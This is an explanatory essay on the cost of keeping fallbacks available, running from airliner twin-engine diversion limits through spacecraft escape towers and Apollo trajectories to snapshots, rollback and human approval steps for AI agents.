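The formula assumes that the two engines fail independently. When an FAA advisory committee proposed longer diversions in the early 2000s, Defense Daily published an objection to that assumption. It quoted the statistician Pierre Sprey's estimate of 1.92 in 100 million for independent failures, which matches the formula's result for an eight-hour flight with a three-hour diversion and a rate of 0.02.

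Suppose that one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. One of the two engines shuts down on about 3.2 flights in 10,000, so both stop for a shared reason on about 3.2 flights in 10 million. Adding the independent failures gives 3.4 in 10 million, about 18 times the independent figure. Shared causes make up most of the risk once they account for more than about one shutdown in 17,000. An engine at the 0.02 threshold shuts down about five times in 250,000 hours, which is too few shutdowns to tell whether shared causes are that rare.

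Twin-engine airliners do sometimes lose power in both engines. In March 2001, a United Airlines 767 climbing out of Hawaii briefly lost power in both. Five months later, an Air Transat A330 ran out of usable fuel over the Atlantic and glided more than 100 miles to the Azores. Both planes landed safely. If engines failed independently, 1,000 extended flights a day would be expected to produce about one double failure in 140 years.

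The objection shows that the estimate is too low, but not that a stricter limit would help much. If both engines stop together, only an airport within gliding distance would help. In the example with one shared cause in 1,000, cutting the limit from three hours to one lowers the total risk by about 4%. A third or fourth engine doesn't help much either, since running out of fuel stops all of them.

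A nearer airport would help if a shared cause stops the engines at different times. Defense Daily cites a Malaysia Airlines 777 that lost oil from both engines in 1999, hours into its flight. The 2007 rules therefore forbid one technician from doing the same job on both engines, according to a guide for airlines (Chiles, 2007). This precaution targets the shared cause itself and costs far less than a longer route.

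The shutdown rate may also miss some engine trouble. Defense Daily points out that a crew with a warning light can throttle an engine back to idle instead of shutting it down. The flight can then continue and no shutdown is counted, although the engine may be more likely to fail badly. The article suggests tracking idled engines as well. This matters for any requirement relaxed on the basis of one number, because people then have a reason to keep that number low.

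Fire may be a greater danger than a second engine failure. Aviation Today's *Safety ETOPS Revisited* (2003) puts smoke events at one every 8,700 hours. At the engine reliability many airlines had reached, a twin had a shutdown about once every 50,000 flying hours, so smoke was roughly six times as common. A fire can destroy an aircraft within tens of minutes, so an airport an hour away is hardly a fallback, and the old rule gave little more protection against fire than the new one.

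For a slower fire, an extra hour or two matters. The FAA therefore requires cargo fire suppression to last for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes. Equipping a 767 for three hours cost about $20,000. When commenters on the 2007 rule also asked for smoke detection standards, the FAA replied that smoke in the cockpit was beyond the scope of its proposal.

### Beyond two hours

In December 1988 the FAA allowed diversions of up to 180 minutes for airlines that had a year's experience at 120 minutes and whose engines met the 0.02 threshold. American Airlines received the first approval in 1989, which allowed it to fly its 767s to Hawaii. The required maintenance recovered part of its cost by preventing engine shutdowns in flight, which airline staff at a 1991 seminar said cost an average of $850,000 each. United Airlines applied the same methods to its four-engine 747s, although the rule didn't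 require it.

Under the existing conditions, airlines would have had to fly the 777 for two years before using its full range. Boeing proposed replacing this service record with tests. It ran an engine through 3,000 cycles to simulate 250,000 hours, and flew eight 180-minute diversions on one engine. These 24 hours equalled all the diversion time that 767s had accumulated in their first five years of extended flights. The FAA accepted the tests and approved the 777 for 180-minute diversions from the start of service in 1995.

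Critics, including a spokesman for a passengers' association, doubted that tests could replace daily use. European regulators at first approved diversion times of only 120 minutes. They required 20,000 hours in service before allowing 180 minutes, or 50,000 hours for one entirely new engine. United limited its 777s to 120 minutes for the first few months to reassure its pilots.

The FAA's reasoning drew on the Airbus A320. After four months, the engines on one version had a shutdown rate of 0.14 per 1,000 hours, seven times the limit for 180-minute diversions, but they had only two shutdowns in two years. One shutdown in an engine's first 7,000 hours gives a rate of 0.14 whether the engine is unreliable or the shutdown was bad luck, so a short record can make an engine look more or less reliable than it is.

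The longest real test of the fallback was in March 2003, when the crew of a United 777 flying from Auckland to Los Angeles shut down an engine over the Pacific after its oil overheated. They flew 177 minutes on the other engine, against headwinds, and landed safely at Kona in Hawaii.

In 2000, the FAA allowed flights in the North Pacific to go up to 207 minutes from an airport on days when weather or airport conditions ruled out a 180-minute route. Chiles explains that the FAA's 2007 rule let airlines fly up to 240 minutes from an airport in certain areas, and beyond 240 minutes between approved pairs of cities. The rule also required approval for passenger aircraft with three or four engines, which had previously had no diversion limit, to fly more than 180 minutes from an airport.

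The FAA argued that most diversions have nothing to do with engines. Defense Daily reports that about one in four involves an engine problem, with the rest due to causes such as illness, unruly passengers or problems with other equipment. Of 73 losses of cabin pressure in cruise between 1980 and 2000, 33 happened on aircraft with more than two engines.

The FAA estimated that the 2007 rule would cost $20.9 million over 16 years, or $12.4 million in present value. Its summary describes the benefits in words, as greater safety and possible fuel savings for twin-engine aircraft. Assuming the loss of an airliner costs $1 billion, the rule would need at least a 1.2% chance of preventing one loss in those 16 years to cover its present-value cost. The FAA exempted cargo aircraft with more than two engines from most of the rule because it could not justify the cost.

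Operators of three- and four-engine aircraft objected that 35 years of safe flights showed the rule was unnecessary. The FAA replied that airlines were now flying over more remote regions, including the Arctic, and that the US military had abandoned diversion airports in the Pacific and the Aleutians.

By 2011, Air New Zealand was flying a 777 from Los Angeles to Auckland under a 240-minute limit, and the FAA had approved the engines of the Boeing 787 for 330 minutes. The 787 entered service with a 180-minute limit because a new requirement for low-fuel warnings delayed the longer approval. Such limits can still lengthen routes. In an example by Chiles, a 180-minute limit adds 240 nautical miles, or about half an hour of flying, to the direct route from Los Angeles to Tahiti.

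As the FAA relaxed the rule, it let twin-engine airliners fly farther from a diversion airport but never made the airport optional. It still states that every long-range passenger aircraft needs one it can reach. The aircraft must carry enough fuel to get there after an engine failure and a loss of cabin pressure at the worst point on the route.

The requirement is strictest before the aircraft commits to the remote part of the route. At departure, the forecast for a diversion airport has to be better than the minimum for landing there. If the weather closes the airport after the aircraft has entered the remote part, the FAA lets the crew turn back, choose another airport or continue, whichever they judge safest.

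## Pricing abort coverage in spaceflight, and flights made without it

An airliner's fallback is an airport, so keeping one within reach mostly takes extra flying time, but a crewed rocket usually has to carry its fallback. This is most often an escape tower, a set of solid-fuel motors on top of the crew's capsule. If the rocket fails during launch, the motors pull the capsule away before the fuel explodes. A flight's abort coverage is the parts of the flight during which the crew could still return alive after a failure. A tower adds coverage, but its mass reduces the payload.

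### Why the cost depends on how long the rocket carries the tower

The speed a rocket stage gains is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its mass at ignition divided by its mass at burnout. Consider an illustrative rocket with two stages. It weighs 500 tonnes when the first stage ignites and 150 tonnes when that stage burns out, and the exhaust leaves at 3.0 km/s. The rocket drops the empty first stage, and the second stage burns from 120 tonnes down to 30 with an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s. The two gains are

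3.0 × ln(500/150) = 3.61 km/s and 4.4 × ln(120/30) = 6.10 km/s.

The total is 9.71 km/s, roughly what a rocket needs to reach orbit once gravity and air resistance have taken their share.

Adding a 7-tonne escape tower that is dropped at first-stage burnout cuts the first stage's speed gain to 3.0 × ln(507/157) = 3.52 km/s, a loss of 0.095 km/s. The rocket can recover this by carrying less payload. Each tonne removed adds about 0.112 km/s to the second stage's gain and 0.013 km/s to the first stage's, for a total of 0.126 km/s (the parts are rounded). Dividing 0.095 by 0.126 gives a payload loss of about 0.8 tonnes.

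If the rocket carries the tower all the way to orbit, the tower is still attached at both burnouts. Each tonne of tower then takes the place of a tonne of payload, so the payload falls by the full 7 tonnes.

| When the rocket drops the 7-tonne tower | Payload lost |
|---|---|
| First-stage burnout | 0.8 t |
| A quarter of the way through the second-stage burn | 1.2 t |
| Halfway | 1.9 t |
| Three-quarters of the way | 3.2 t |
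| In orbit | 7.0 t |

Carrying the 7 tonnes through the last quarter of the burn reduces performance more than carrying them up to that point, because the rocket is much lighter by then. They add less than 5% to its mass at first-stage burnout and nearly a quarter at the end.

### The Apollo and Orion towers

NASA has published figures for Orion, the capsule it now uses for flights to the Moon. Tartabini, in *Integrated Flight Performance Analysis of a Launch Abort System Concept*, studied an early version that NASA planned to launch on a rocket called Ares I. The abort tower weighed 14,000 pounds (6.4 tonnes) and the capsule 18,900 pounds. From the launch pad, the tower's main motor had to lift the capsule high enough for its parachutes to open. Near the speed of sound, it had to overcome drag strong enough to slow the capsule at about 7 g.

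The plan was to drop the abort tower 30 seconds after the second-stage engine reached full thrust. When Tartabini moved that time by up to 20 seconds either way, the payload changed by only 150 to 200 pounds (70 to 90 kg). Keeping the tower much longer than that reduced the payload significantly. He did not think it could be dropped before the first stage separated, because only the tower could pull the crew away from a solid-fuel booster that was still burning.

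After the tower is dropped, Orion's service module, the section behind the capsule that holds its main engine, could still push the capsule clear of the rocket. Tartabini suggested keeping the tower for another 20 to 30 seconds so that the crew would have both methods available for about the first minute of the second-stage burn.

Apollo followed the same pattern in the 1960s. Its tower weighed about 4 tonnes, and the astronauts dropped it shortly after the second stage ignited, leaving the service module's engine to handle later aborts. Apollo also carried about 1,000 pounds of ballast to keep the capsule and tower stable during an escape. Orion's designers replaced the ballast with a small steering motor.

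Engineers have also looked for ways to recover some of the payload. *Launch Abort Systems Overview* (McGowan, 2010) describes a proposal to fire the unused escape motor during a normal launch, which in theory could add 1,000 pounds to the mass reaching orbit. But the capsule would have needed strengthening to withstand the pull, and the added structure outweighed the gain. Firing several smaller motors one after another avoided that problem and added about 650 pounds, but raised concerns about the fuel supply to the second-stage engine. Orion's designers chose a single-motor tower.

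### How often crews have needed to escape

In the break-even rule, the value of a tower depends on p, the chance that the crew needs it, and q, the chance that it then works. McGowan estimates that launch rockets have historically been about 90% reliable overall, and that those cleared to carry people have been about 99% reliable. Designers aim for escape systems that save the crew in nine failures out of ten. A system that met this target on a 99% reliable rocket would lose the crew in about one launch in 1,000.

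The record of crewed flight gives roughly the same value of p. Countries have made about 370 attempts to launch people into orbit since 1961, and four failed in a way that threatened the crew's lives.

| Year | Flight | What happened | Fallback | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Soyuz 18a | A spent stage failed to separate properly | The spacecraft's own engine, after the tower had gone | Survived |
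| 1983 | Soyuz T-10-1 | Fire on the launch pad | Escape tower | Survived |
| 1986 | Space Shuttle Challenger | A booster joint leaked and the vehicle broke up | None | Seven died |
| 2018 | Soyuz MS-10 | A booster struck the rocket's core | Motors on the nose covering, after the tower had gone | Survived |

Four failures in 370 is about one in 90, but with so few events the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 340 to one in 36. Escape worked in all three cases where the crew had a means of escape, which rules out, with 95% confidence, only values of q below about 37%.

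The 1983 escape came close to failing. McGowan reports that a fuel valve opened 90 seconds before lift-off and spilled fuel onto the pad. The resulting fire burned through the wiring that should have triggered the escape tower automatically, and the cosmonauts' attempts to fire it by hand also failed. Controllers fired it 10 seconds after the flames appeared, when the rocket was already leaning 20 degrees.

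Two of the three escapes happened after the tower had been jettisoned, so a designer who counted only the tower would have missed much of the protection that crews have used.

Suppose a kilogram in orbit is worth $5,000, and losing the crew and rocket costs $1 billion, the value used for an airliner in the previous section. With p at 1% and q at 90%, the rule values complete coverage at $9 million a launch. If half of all failures come while the illustrative rocket still has its tower, the tower is worth $4.5 million, which is close to its cost of about $3.8 million in payload plus the price of the tower itself. The $1 billion is probably too low, since NASA did not fly the Shuttle for 32 months after losing Challenger. Carrying the tower to orbit would cost $35 million in payload, far more than complete coverage is worth.

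Once the service module can take over, the tower is worth only its improvement over the service module. Suppose the tower would save the crew in 90% of failures and the service module in 80%. Keeping the tower for Tartabini's extra 20 seconds costs up to $450,000 in payload. To justify that, the rocket would need a 0.45% chance of failing in those 20 seconds, which is almost half the risk of the entire launch.

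### Apollo's free path home

Apollo 8, 10 and 11 flew a free-return path on the way to the Moon. If the main engine failed to put the craft into lunar orbit, the Moon's gravity would bend its course back towards Earth, and small thrusters could make the remaining corrections.

Abort coverage restricted where astronauts could land. Cappellari (1972) explains in *Where on the Moon?* that planners kept the first landing within about 5 degrees of the lunar equator and, to allow enough time for radio tracking, within 45 degrees either side of the centre of the near side. This area is about 2% of the Moon's surface. The restriction mattered little at first, because almost any site would do for a first landing, but it mattered much more once scientists wanted to explore particular places.

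NASA was preparing to drop free return two days before Apollo 11 made the first Moon landing. According to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, the requirements for Apollo 12, dated 18 July 1969, allowed a "hybrid" path that saved fuel.

Apollo 12, 13 and 14 left Earth on a free-return path and moved off it about a day later with a small burn. By then the crew had docked with the lunar module, the craft meant to take two of them to the surface, and its descent engine could send them home from the new path if the main engine failed. Apollo 15, 16 and 17 went straight onto that kind of path. For at least the first five hours, and usually for 30 to 60, the small thrusters could bring the crew back if they failed to dock with the lunar module.

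Apollo 12 and 14 landed within 5 degrees of the equator, so they benefited mainly by saving fuel, which let them carry more scientific equipment. Entering lunar orbit used more than two-thirds of the main engine's propellant, so savings there mattered most. The later missions could also reach sites farther from the equator. Apollo 15 landed about 26 degrees north and Apollo 17 about 20 degrees north.

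### What the replacement fallback did not cover

The descent engine was a weaker fallback than free return. Weeks before the first landing, Patten (1969) issued a memo, *Hybrid mission effects on the Apollo 11 LOI Abort Plan*, with calculations of what would happen if the main engine stopped partway through the roughly six-minute burn into lunar orbit. The calculations covered the planned launch of Apollo 11 and two later dates on which it would have needed a hybrid path.

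| Launch date | Path | Speed change needed to get home if the burn never starts | Part of the burn that the descent engine can't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Free return | almost none | none |
| 21 July | Hybrid | about 285 m/s | 48 seconds |
| 13 September | Hybrid | about 130 m/s | 8 seconds |

On the July hybrid path, the gap ran from 1 minute 10 seconds into the burn to 1 minute 58 seconds. If the main engine stopped in that interval, the crew would have to use up the descent engine's fuel, discard that engine and finish with the lunar module's second engine, meant for leaving the Moon. The second engine had enough fuel, but the planners had not yet established that it could steer the joined spacecraft, though engineers had simulated the manoeuvre successfully.

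The planners also worked out what a crew should do if the main engine began to malfunction inside the gap. Normally the crew could shut it down and head home 15 minutes later, but Patten's analysis recommended against this inside the gap. In one example, the engine needed to provide another 110 m/s to reach the point where the descent engine could take over, whereas an immediate return would have needed about 400 m/s.

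Apollo 13 tested the new fallback in April 1970. An oxygen tank burst 56 hours after launch, when the crew had already left the free-return path. They used the lunar module's descent engine to return to that path and came home safely. The rescue depended on the tank bursting before the landing, while the lunar module was still attached and full of supplies. After a landing, the crew would have had neither the descent engine nor most of those supplies.

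Planners also reduced the reserve of fuel that the main spacecraft carried to rescue a lunar module stranded in lunar orbit. Cappellari reports that this fuel reduced the area where missions could land. For Apollo 11, 12 and 13, the reserve was 240 m/s, which covered even improbable triple failures. Later missions carried 180 m/s, enough for every double failure that planners could conceive of.

The lunar module's ascent engine had no backup, according to a NASA report on the module's descent and ascent. The small thrusters could finish the ascent only if the engine failed in the last 30 seconds. Any backup would have meant carrying a second engine down to the surface and back up, so NASA relied on a simple engine with few parts that could fail.

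In April 2026 NASA again used a free-return trajectory for Artemis II, the first crewed flight to the Moon since 1972. Aviation Week reports that the crew spent a day checking Orion's systems before its engine fired for 5 minutes 50 seconds and sent them towards the Moon. That burn also set up their return. They looped once around the far side, as *Splashdown! Artemis 2 astronauts return to Earth after historic NASA mission* describes, and landed in the Pacific on 10 April. The route ruled out entering lunar orbit, which a test flight of the spacecraft didn't need to do.

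### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Its two solid-fuel boosters burned for about the first two minutes of each launch and could not be shut down once lit. The crew had no reliable way to escape until the boosters burned out. After that, if the main engines failed, the crew could return to the launch site, land across the Atlantic or settle for a lower orbit, depending on how far the shuttle had got.

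The first four Space Shuttle flights carried two astronauts with ejection seats, though an astronaut who ejected while the boosters were burning might have fallen through the exhaust. NASA disabled the seats when it began to fly larger crews. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of Challenger in 1986, found that managers had considered escape systems several times and rejected them as being of limited use, technically infeasible, or too expensive and time-consuming.

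Those judgements depended heavily on p, the chance of a loss. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If a loss is put at $1 billion and an escape system works nine times in ten, the system is worth $9 million a flight by the engineers' estimate and $9,000 by the managers'. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on the 25th flight. Over the whole programme, one launch in 135 killed its crew, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

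The commission recommended an escape system for controlled gliding flight, but not one that would work during the booster burn. NASA added a pole that let the crew bail out and clear the wing, though it would not have saved the Challenger crew. For the first two minutes of flight, the commission's remedy was to lower the probability of failure by having NASA redesign the booster joint that had leaked.

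In 2003 Columbia broke up during reentry because foam had damaged its wing during launch. A launch escape system could not have helped once Columbia reached orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA replace the Shuttle as soon as possible, and that the next crew vehicle put safety ahead of low cost and reusability. The 2005 Orion requirements called for a vehicle ten times safer than the Shuttle, and Tartabini notes that NASA designed Orion so that the crew could abort at any time.

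### Starship

SpaceX is developing Starship, a fully reusable rocket meant to carry people to the Moon and Mars. The crew would ride in the upper stage, and the design has no separate escape system. Unless the crew travelled in a detachable capsule, an escape tower would have to lift the whole ship while it still held more than a thousand tonnes of fuel.

SpaceX argues that frequent flights can make Starship reliable enough to go without an abort system. CEO Elon Musk said in 2020 that Starship would fly hundreds of satellite missions before it carried people. The ship also has several engines, so it may survive the failure of one. SpaceX can point to its smaller Falcon rockets, which flew more than 300 successful missions in a row before a failure in July 2024. With 95% confidence, a run of that length rules out a Falcon failure rate above about 1%.

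That is about as reliable as crewed rockets already are, before counting their escape systems. To show that Starship is as safe as McGowan's combination, which would lose one crew in 1,000 launches, SpaceX would need about 3,000 flights in a row without a failure. At 100 flights a year, this would take 30 years. With only several hundred flights, the company would also need engineering analysis, such as tests of how the ship copes with a failed engine.

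Critics can also point to Starship's record. ProPublica's *How Elon Musk's SpaceX Rockets Put Passenger Planes at Risk* reports that the rocket exploded at unexpected points in three of its five launches in 2025. SpaceX introduced a redesigned version in May 2026, so earlier flights are weaker evidence about it. On a later test, three booster engines had problems, and only eight of 13 fired for landing, according to CBS News' *Watch Live*. Flight rates can also fall short of plans. NASA planned to fly the Shuttle 24 times a year by 1990 but never flew it more than nine times in a year.

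SpaceX keeps fallbacks on its test flights to protect people on the ground. For Starship's first flight to orbit, on 28 September 2026, it planned two engine firings. According to CBS News, the first would leave the ship on a path to a safe splashdown even if SpaceX lost control of it. The second, an 11-second firing to reach orbit, would go ahead only if the ship's systems were healthy. Six weeks later, SpaceX called off an attempt to catch the returning booster at the launch pad and sent it to an offshore splashdown instead (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*).

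Private customers have signed up for Starship trips to the Moon and Mars, with no firm dates, according to WTOP News' *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026). NASA's plan does not require Starship to have a launch escape system, because its astronauts will leave Earth in Orion, which has an escape tower. In orbit around the Moon, they will transfer to a lander, either Starship or a rival built by Blue Origin. The first landing could come in 2028.

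The transfer doesn't solve the problem of getting home from the surface. In March 2026 NASA's inspector general reported that the agency has no way to rescue a crew stranded on the Moon or in space, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*. The inspector general also found gaps in NASA's analyses of how a crew might survive a serious failure. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*, the planned uncrewed test landings would not fully match the conditions of a crewed one, and NASA had not ensured that Starship would meet its requirement for manual control. The inspector general wrote the report before 27 February, when NASA announced an extra test flight in Earth orbit, on which Orion will practise docking with one or both landers before the first landing.

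## Measuring what recoverable endpoints would cost an AI agent

An AI agent works in a loop. At each step, a language model reads the task and the results so far, then chooses an action, such as editing a file or sending a request to a website. Under a fallback requirement, every segment of the agent's work, whether one step or fifty, must end in a state that someone can undo or safely leave as it is.

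A state is safe to leave if the agent could stop there for good with an acceptable loss. Suppose an agent moves customer records from an old database to a new one. If it copies all the records and then deletes the old ones, it can stop at any point before the deletion without harm. If it deletes each record as soon as it has moved it, stopping halfway leaves the records split between two systems. The developer then has to treat the whole move as one segment that the agent should start only if it can finish.

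Much of what an agent changes is data, and copying data takes far fewer resources than carrying an escape tower into space. But restoring a copy can't undo a customer's reading of an email or a payment that a bank has settled. The burden of the requirement therefore depends on how many of a task's actions affect things beyond the data that the developer can save.

### Which actions an agent can undo

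*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by their effect on the world outside the agent. The paper studies users who change their instructions halfway through a task. Such a change leaves the agent in much the same position as a failure does, because the agent has to deal with the effects of what it has already done.

| Class of action | Example | What going back costs |
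|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading a file, searching the web | Nothing |
| Reversible | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | Usually little |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee | The fee, whatever the agent does |
| Irreversible | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data | No remedy exists, or its cost is prohibitive |

A compensable action meets the requirement if the developer accepts the cost of the remedy. An action's class can also depend on its circumstances. For example, deleting a file is irreversible unless a copy exists.

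The reversibility ratio of a task is the share of the agent's available tools that change nothing or have reversible effects. If an agent has nine tools for reading and drafting and three for sending, booking and paying, the ratio is 0.75. A developer can calculate it before the task starts, which makes it convenient for comparing tasks.

The ratio is based on the number of tools, however, while the cost depends on the actions an agent takes. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a run of n steps should contain at least (1 − ratio) × n actions that are costly or impossible to undo, but this holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. For a 200-step run at a ratio of 0.75, the formula gives at least 50 such actions. An agent that reads and drafts for 198 steps, then sends one message and makes one payment, takes only two. A developer with records of past runs would get a better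 estimate by counting the actions in them.

Their experiment gives the ratio partial support. An agent carried out simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, and the researchers changed its instructions just after it took its first action that couldn't be exactly undone. The agent undid the conflicting work and carried on, and another model scored the result from 1 to 5. Compared with an agent given the final instructions from the start, it scored 0.19 points lower at a ratio of 1, 0.77 lower at 0.75, 0.68 lower at 0.5 and 0.44 lower at 0.25. Recovery was worse when the agent couldn't exactly undo some of its actions, but it didn't get steadily worse as the share of those actions grew.

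### Saving the agent's state

To make an agent's changes reversible, a developer can run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and save snapshots of the sandbox as the agent works. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox that can save and restore an agent's state in milliseconds. An agent's successive states are very similar, so DeltaBox saves only the differences between them.

*Planarian* (2026) describes another system with lightweight snapshots and measures how much time it adds. Because a language model's outputs vary from run to run, the researchers recorded an agent's actions once and replayed the recording with Planarian, with full snapshots, and with no snapshots. Planarian took a snapshot after every action.

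| Work | Added time, full snapshots | Added time, Planarian |
|---|---|---|
| Nine system-administration tasks | 20% | 1% |
| Tasks in deploying and running software | 59% | less than 3% |

Most of the system-administration tasks made little use of the file system, which helps to explain the low figures in that row.

Some of the saving can also happen while the agent waits for the language model. *TideSand* (2026) describes a system that starts a snapshot when the agent sends the model a request. If the model takes five seconds to reply and the snapshot takes one, the user sees no delay, although the snapshot still uses computing power. TideSand takes snapshots before fewer than 3% of actions, and they use less than 2% of the processor's time. It uses rollback to relieve overloaded machines, so its snapshot rate doesn't show how many an agent would need to recover from its own mistakes.

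Saving less often also lowers the cost. Suppose a task has 200 steps of 10 seconds each, a snapshot takes 1 second, and one failure per task sends the agent back to its last snapshot. With a snapshot every k steps, the agent spends about 200/k seconds saving and repeats about k/2 steps, or 5k seconds of work. The total,

200/k + 5k,

is lowest at about k = 6, where it comes to 63 seconds. Saving after every step costs 205 seconds. Each segment then lasts six steps, which is acceptable as long as nothing the agent does in those six steps reaches beyond the sandbox.

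### Restoring it

Loading a snapshot can take very little time. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's changes in a separate copy of its files until the task passes a check, so rolling back means discarding the copy. In 15 trials with deliberately faulty steps, the rollback took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent's work could resume correctly every time. The ordinary restore command in Git, a widely used version-control program, took 11 milliseconds but typically left 73 differences in the files, and the work couldn't resume in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 trials and failed where the agent had changed file permissions.

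The larger cost of going back is usually the work that the agent has to repeat. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, measured it in energy. They took 30 tasks that a model normally completes, interrupted each one with a temporary failure, and compared ways of recovering. They divided the energy of all runs, including the failed ones, by the number of runs that ended correctly. When a tool failed late in the task, they obtained these results:

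| Recovery | Correct runs out of 30 | Energy per run | Energy per correct run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the task again | 28 | 1,711 J | 1,833 J |
| Continue after an error notice | 24 | 1,208 J | 1,510 J |
| Continue, with a report of the tools' actual state | 26 | 1,337 J | 1,543 J |
| Roll back to the start of the interrupted request | 27 | 1,295 J | 1,439 J |

Continuing used the least energy per run, but rolling back used the least per correct run because it succeeded more often. The difference in success is three runs out of 30, which could be chance.

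Starting again makes more sense early in a task. Across the failures they tested, it used 22% less energy per correct run than continuing when the failure came early, while continuing used 24% less when the failure came late. The researchers derived a condition for the crossover. Let S be the energy already spent, E the energy of a full run, and D the extra energy that continuing uses beyond the unfinished part of the task. If starting again succeeds r times as often as continuing, it is cheaper when

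S < (r − 1) × E + r × D.

With E at 1,000 joules, D at 100 and success rates of 28 and 24 out of 30, the right-hand side is about 283 joules, so the agent should start again if it has used less than about 28% of a full run's energy and continue otherwise. With a rollback point in the middle of the task, the agent doesn't have to make this choice.

Panigrahy and colleagues didn't measure the energy needed to restore the tools themselves. This probably matters little here because their tools tracked things like simulated travel bookings, but restoring a large database would take more energy.

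### Waiting for a person

The usual precaution for an irreversible action is to ask a person before the agent takes it. Cordon holds outgoing actions, such as messages, in a queue until it has checked the whole task, then releases them, cancels them or asks for approval. Chen and colleagues ran it on 45 workflows, each with a risky effect, such as sending out data derived from a password.

| Treatment of risky actions | Mean time per workflow | Change | Calls to the model |
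|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 25.55 s | | 162 |
| Ask, and approve everything | 31.35 s | +22.7% | 119 |
| Reject | 23.64 s | −7.5% | 125 |
| Mixture | 31.12 s | +21.8% | 127 |

Rejection saved time because it ended runs before the agent finished its later steps. Those runs didn't do what the agent set out to do, so the 7.5% isn't a productivity gain.

The 22.7% is also specific to this test. Excluding the wait for approval, all three treatments took 24.6% to 27.9% less time than running without checks, mainly because the agent made fewer calls to the model. The waits must therefore have averaged about 12 or 13 seconds, which is very fast for someone with other work to do. If each approval had taken ten minutes, a 25-second job would have taken more than ten minutes.

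Cordon's own bookkeeping took 22% to 23% of the running time, again leaving out the waits, but in these workflows the shorter runs more than made up for it. On a harmless task, where Cordon has nothing to cut short, the same bookkeeping would add roughly 30% to the running time. Cordon didn't seem to make the agent less capable. On one standard set of harmless tasks, the agent succeeded 90% of the time with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On another, it succeeded 100% of the time either way.

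In return, Cordon prevented the risky effect in all 45 workflows. Methods adapted from existing defences prevented it in 14, and the unprotected agent went through with it every time. Chen and colleagues designed both the system and the workflows, so risks chosen by someone else would be a harder test.

### A task of 200 steps

The earlier task has 200 steps of 10 seconds each, which take 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. On each of 198 steps, the agent works in its sandbox and saves a snapshot, which takes 1 second. The other two steps are irreversible, perhaps a payment and a message to a customer, and each needs an approval that takes ten minutes to arrive.

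| Case | Agent's own work | Snapshots | Waiting | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two approvals | 2,000 s | 198 s (10%) | 1,200 s (60%) | 70% |
| One approval covering both actions | 2,000 s | 198 s (10%) | 600 s (30%) | 40% |
| Agent and snapshots ten times faster, two approvals | 200 s | 20 s (10%) | 1,200 s (600%) | 610% |
| Agent and snapshots ten times faster, one approval | 200 s | 20 s (10%) | 600 s (300%) | 310% |

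Cutting the snapshot overhead to Planarian's 1% would reduce the total overhead in the top row from 70% to 61%, while merging the approvals would reduce it to 40%. Speeding up the agent raises the percentage, because the people it waits for don't get faster. With an agent ten times faster, the whole job, including the waits, takes 24 minutes instead of 57, so it finishes only 2.4 times faster.

Merging approvals works only when the agent can hold both actions until the same moment. If the message to the customer has to quote a confirmation number that the bank issues after the payment, the agent can't write the message in advance. The approver may also check each action less carefully when one request covers ten, which would lower q, the chance that the fallback works.

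These percentages measure how long the user waits for one task. An agent that works on other tasks in the meantime loses much less output, and the main burden is then on the approver's attention. An agent can also avoid the wait by asking early, for example when the payment details are ready ten minutes before it needs the answer and it has other steps to carry out.

### Whether rollback makes agents more successful

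An agent that can return to a saved point can also try again, so the benefits of the requirement might offset its overhead. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Its system saves the agent's files and conversation each time the model makes a decision. The agent can look through the saved points, return to one, and take along a note on what went wrong.

The researchers built 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist. When the agent submitted its work, it learned only the first item it had failed. A run ended when the agent succeeded or failed the same item five times in a row. The researchers compared rollback with carrying on, starting over with notes from earlier attempts, and having a small safety model review each action in advance. They also ran three of these strategies on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public set of 89 command-line tasks.

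| Strategy | GPT-5.4, 82 tasks | GPT-5.4 mini, 82 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Start over with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Review each action in advance | 34.1% | 36.2% | not tested |
| Roll back with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

Rollback did best in every column, and it helped most on the tasks that took longest without it. One task shows why. An agent had to repair a software library and then build a catalogue of image files, six of them deliberately damaged, without altering the originals. An agent without rollback ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, overwrote the damaged files and never managed to recreate them exactly. An agent that started over recovered the files each time but lost its repairs, and failed 26 times in a row. An agent with rollback made the same mistake, went back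 to the moment before it, kept its repairs and finished the task.

A developer can weigh this gain against the added time by dividing time by success rate, as Panigrahy and colleagues do with energy. On the 82 tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 1.41 times as often with rollback, so its runs could take up to 41% longer without increasing the time per success. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 the margin is less than 6%, based on four extra tasks out of 89. Snapshots that add 1% to run time fit within both margins, and those that add 10% fit only within the larger one. Two ten-minute approvals in a 33-minute task exceed both. The steps that an agent repeats after a rollback also add time, and Zhuang and colleagues put no limit on the length of a run.

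The 82 tasks suit rollback particularly well because the researchers chose work in which routine operations destroy information. For example, rewriting a project's history can erase a colleague's unmerged changes. The agent also received a signal from a checker when it had failed. The researchers acknowledge that their system depends on this signal, which many deployed agents don't have.
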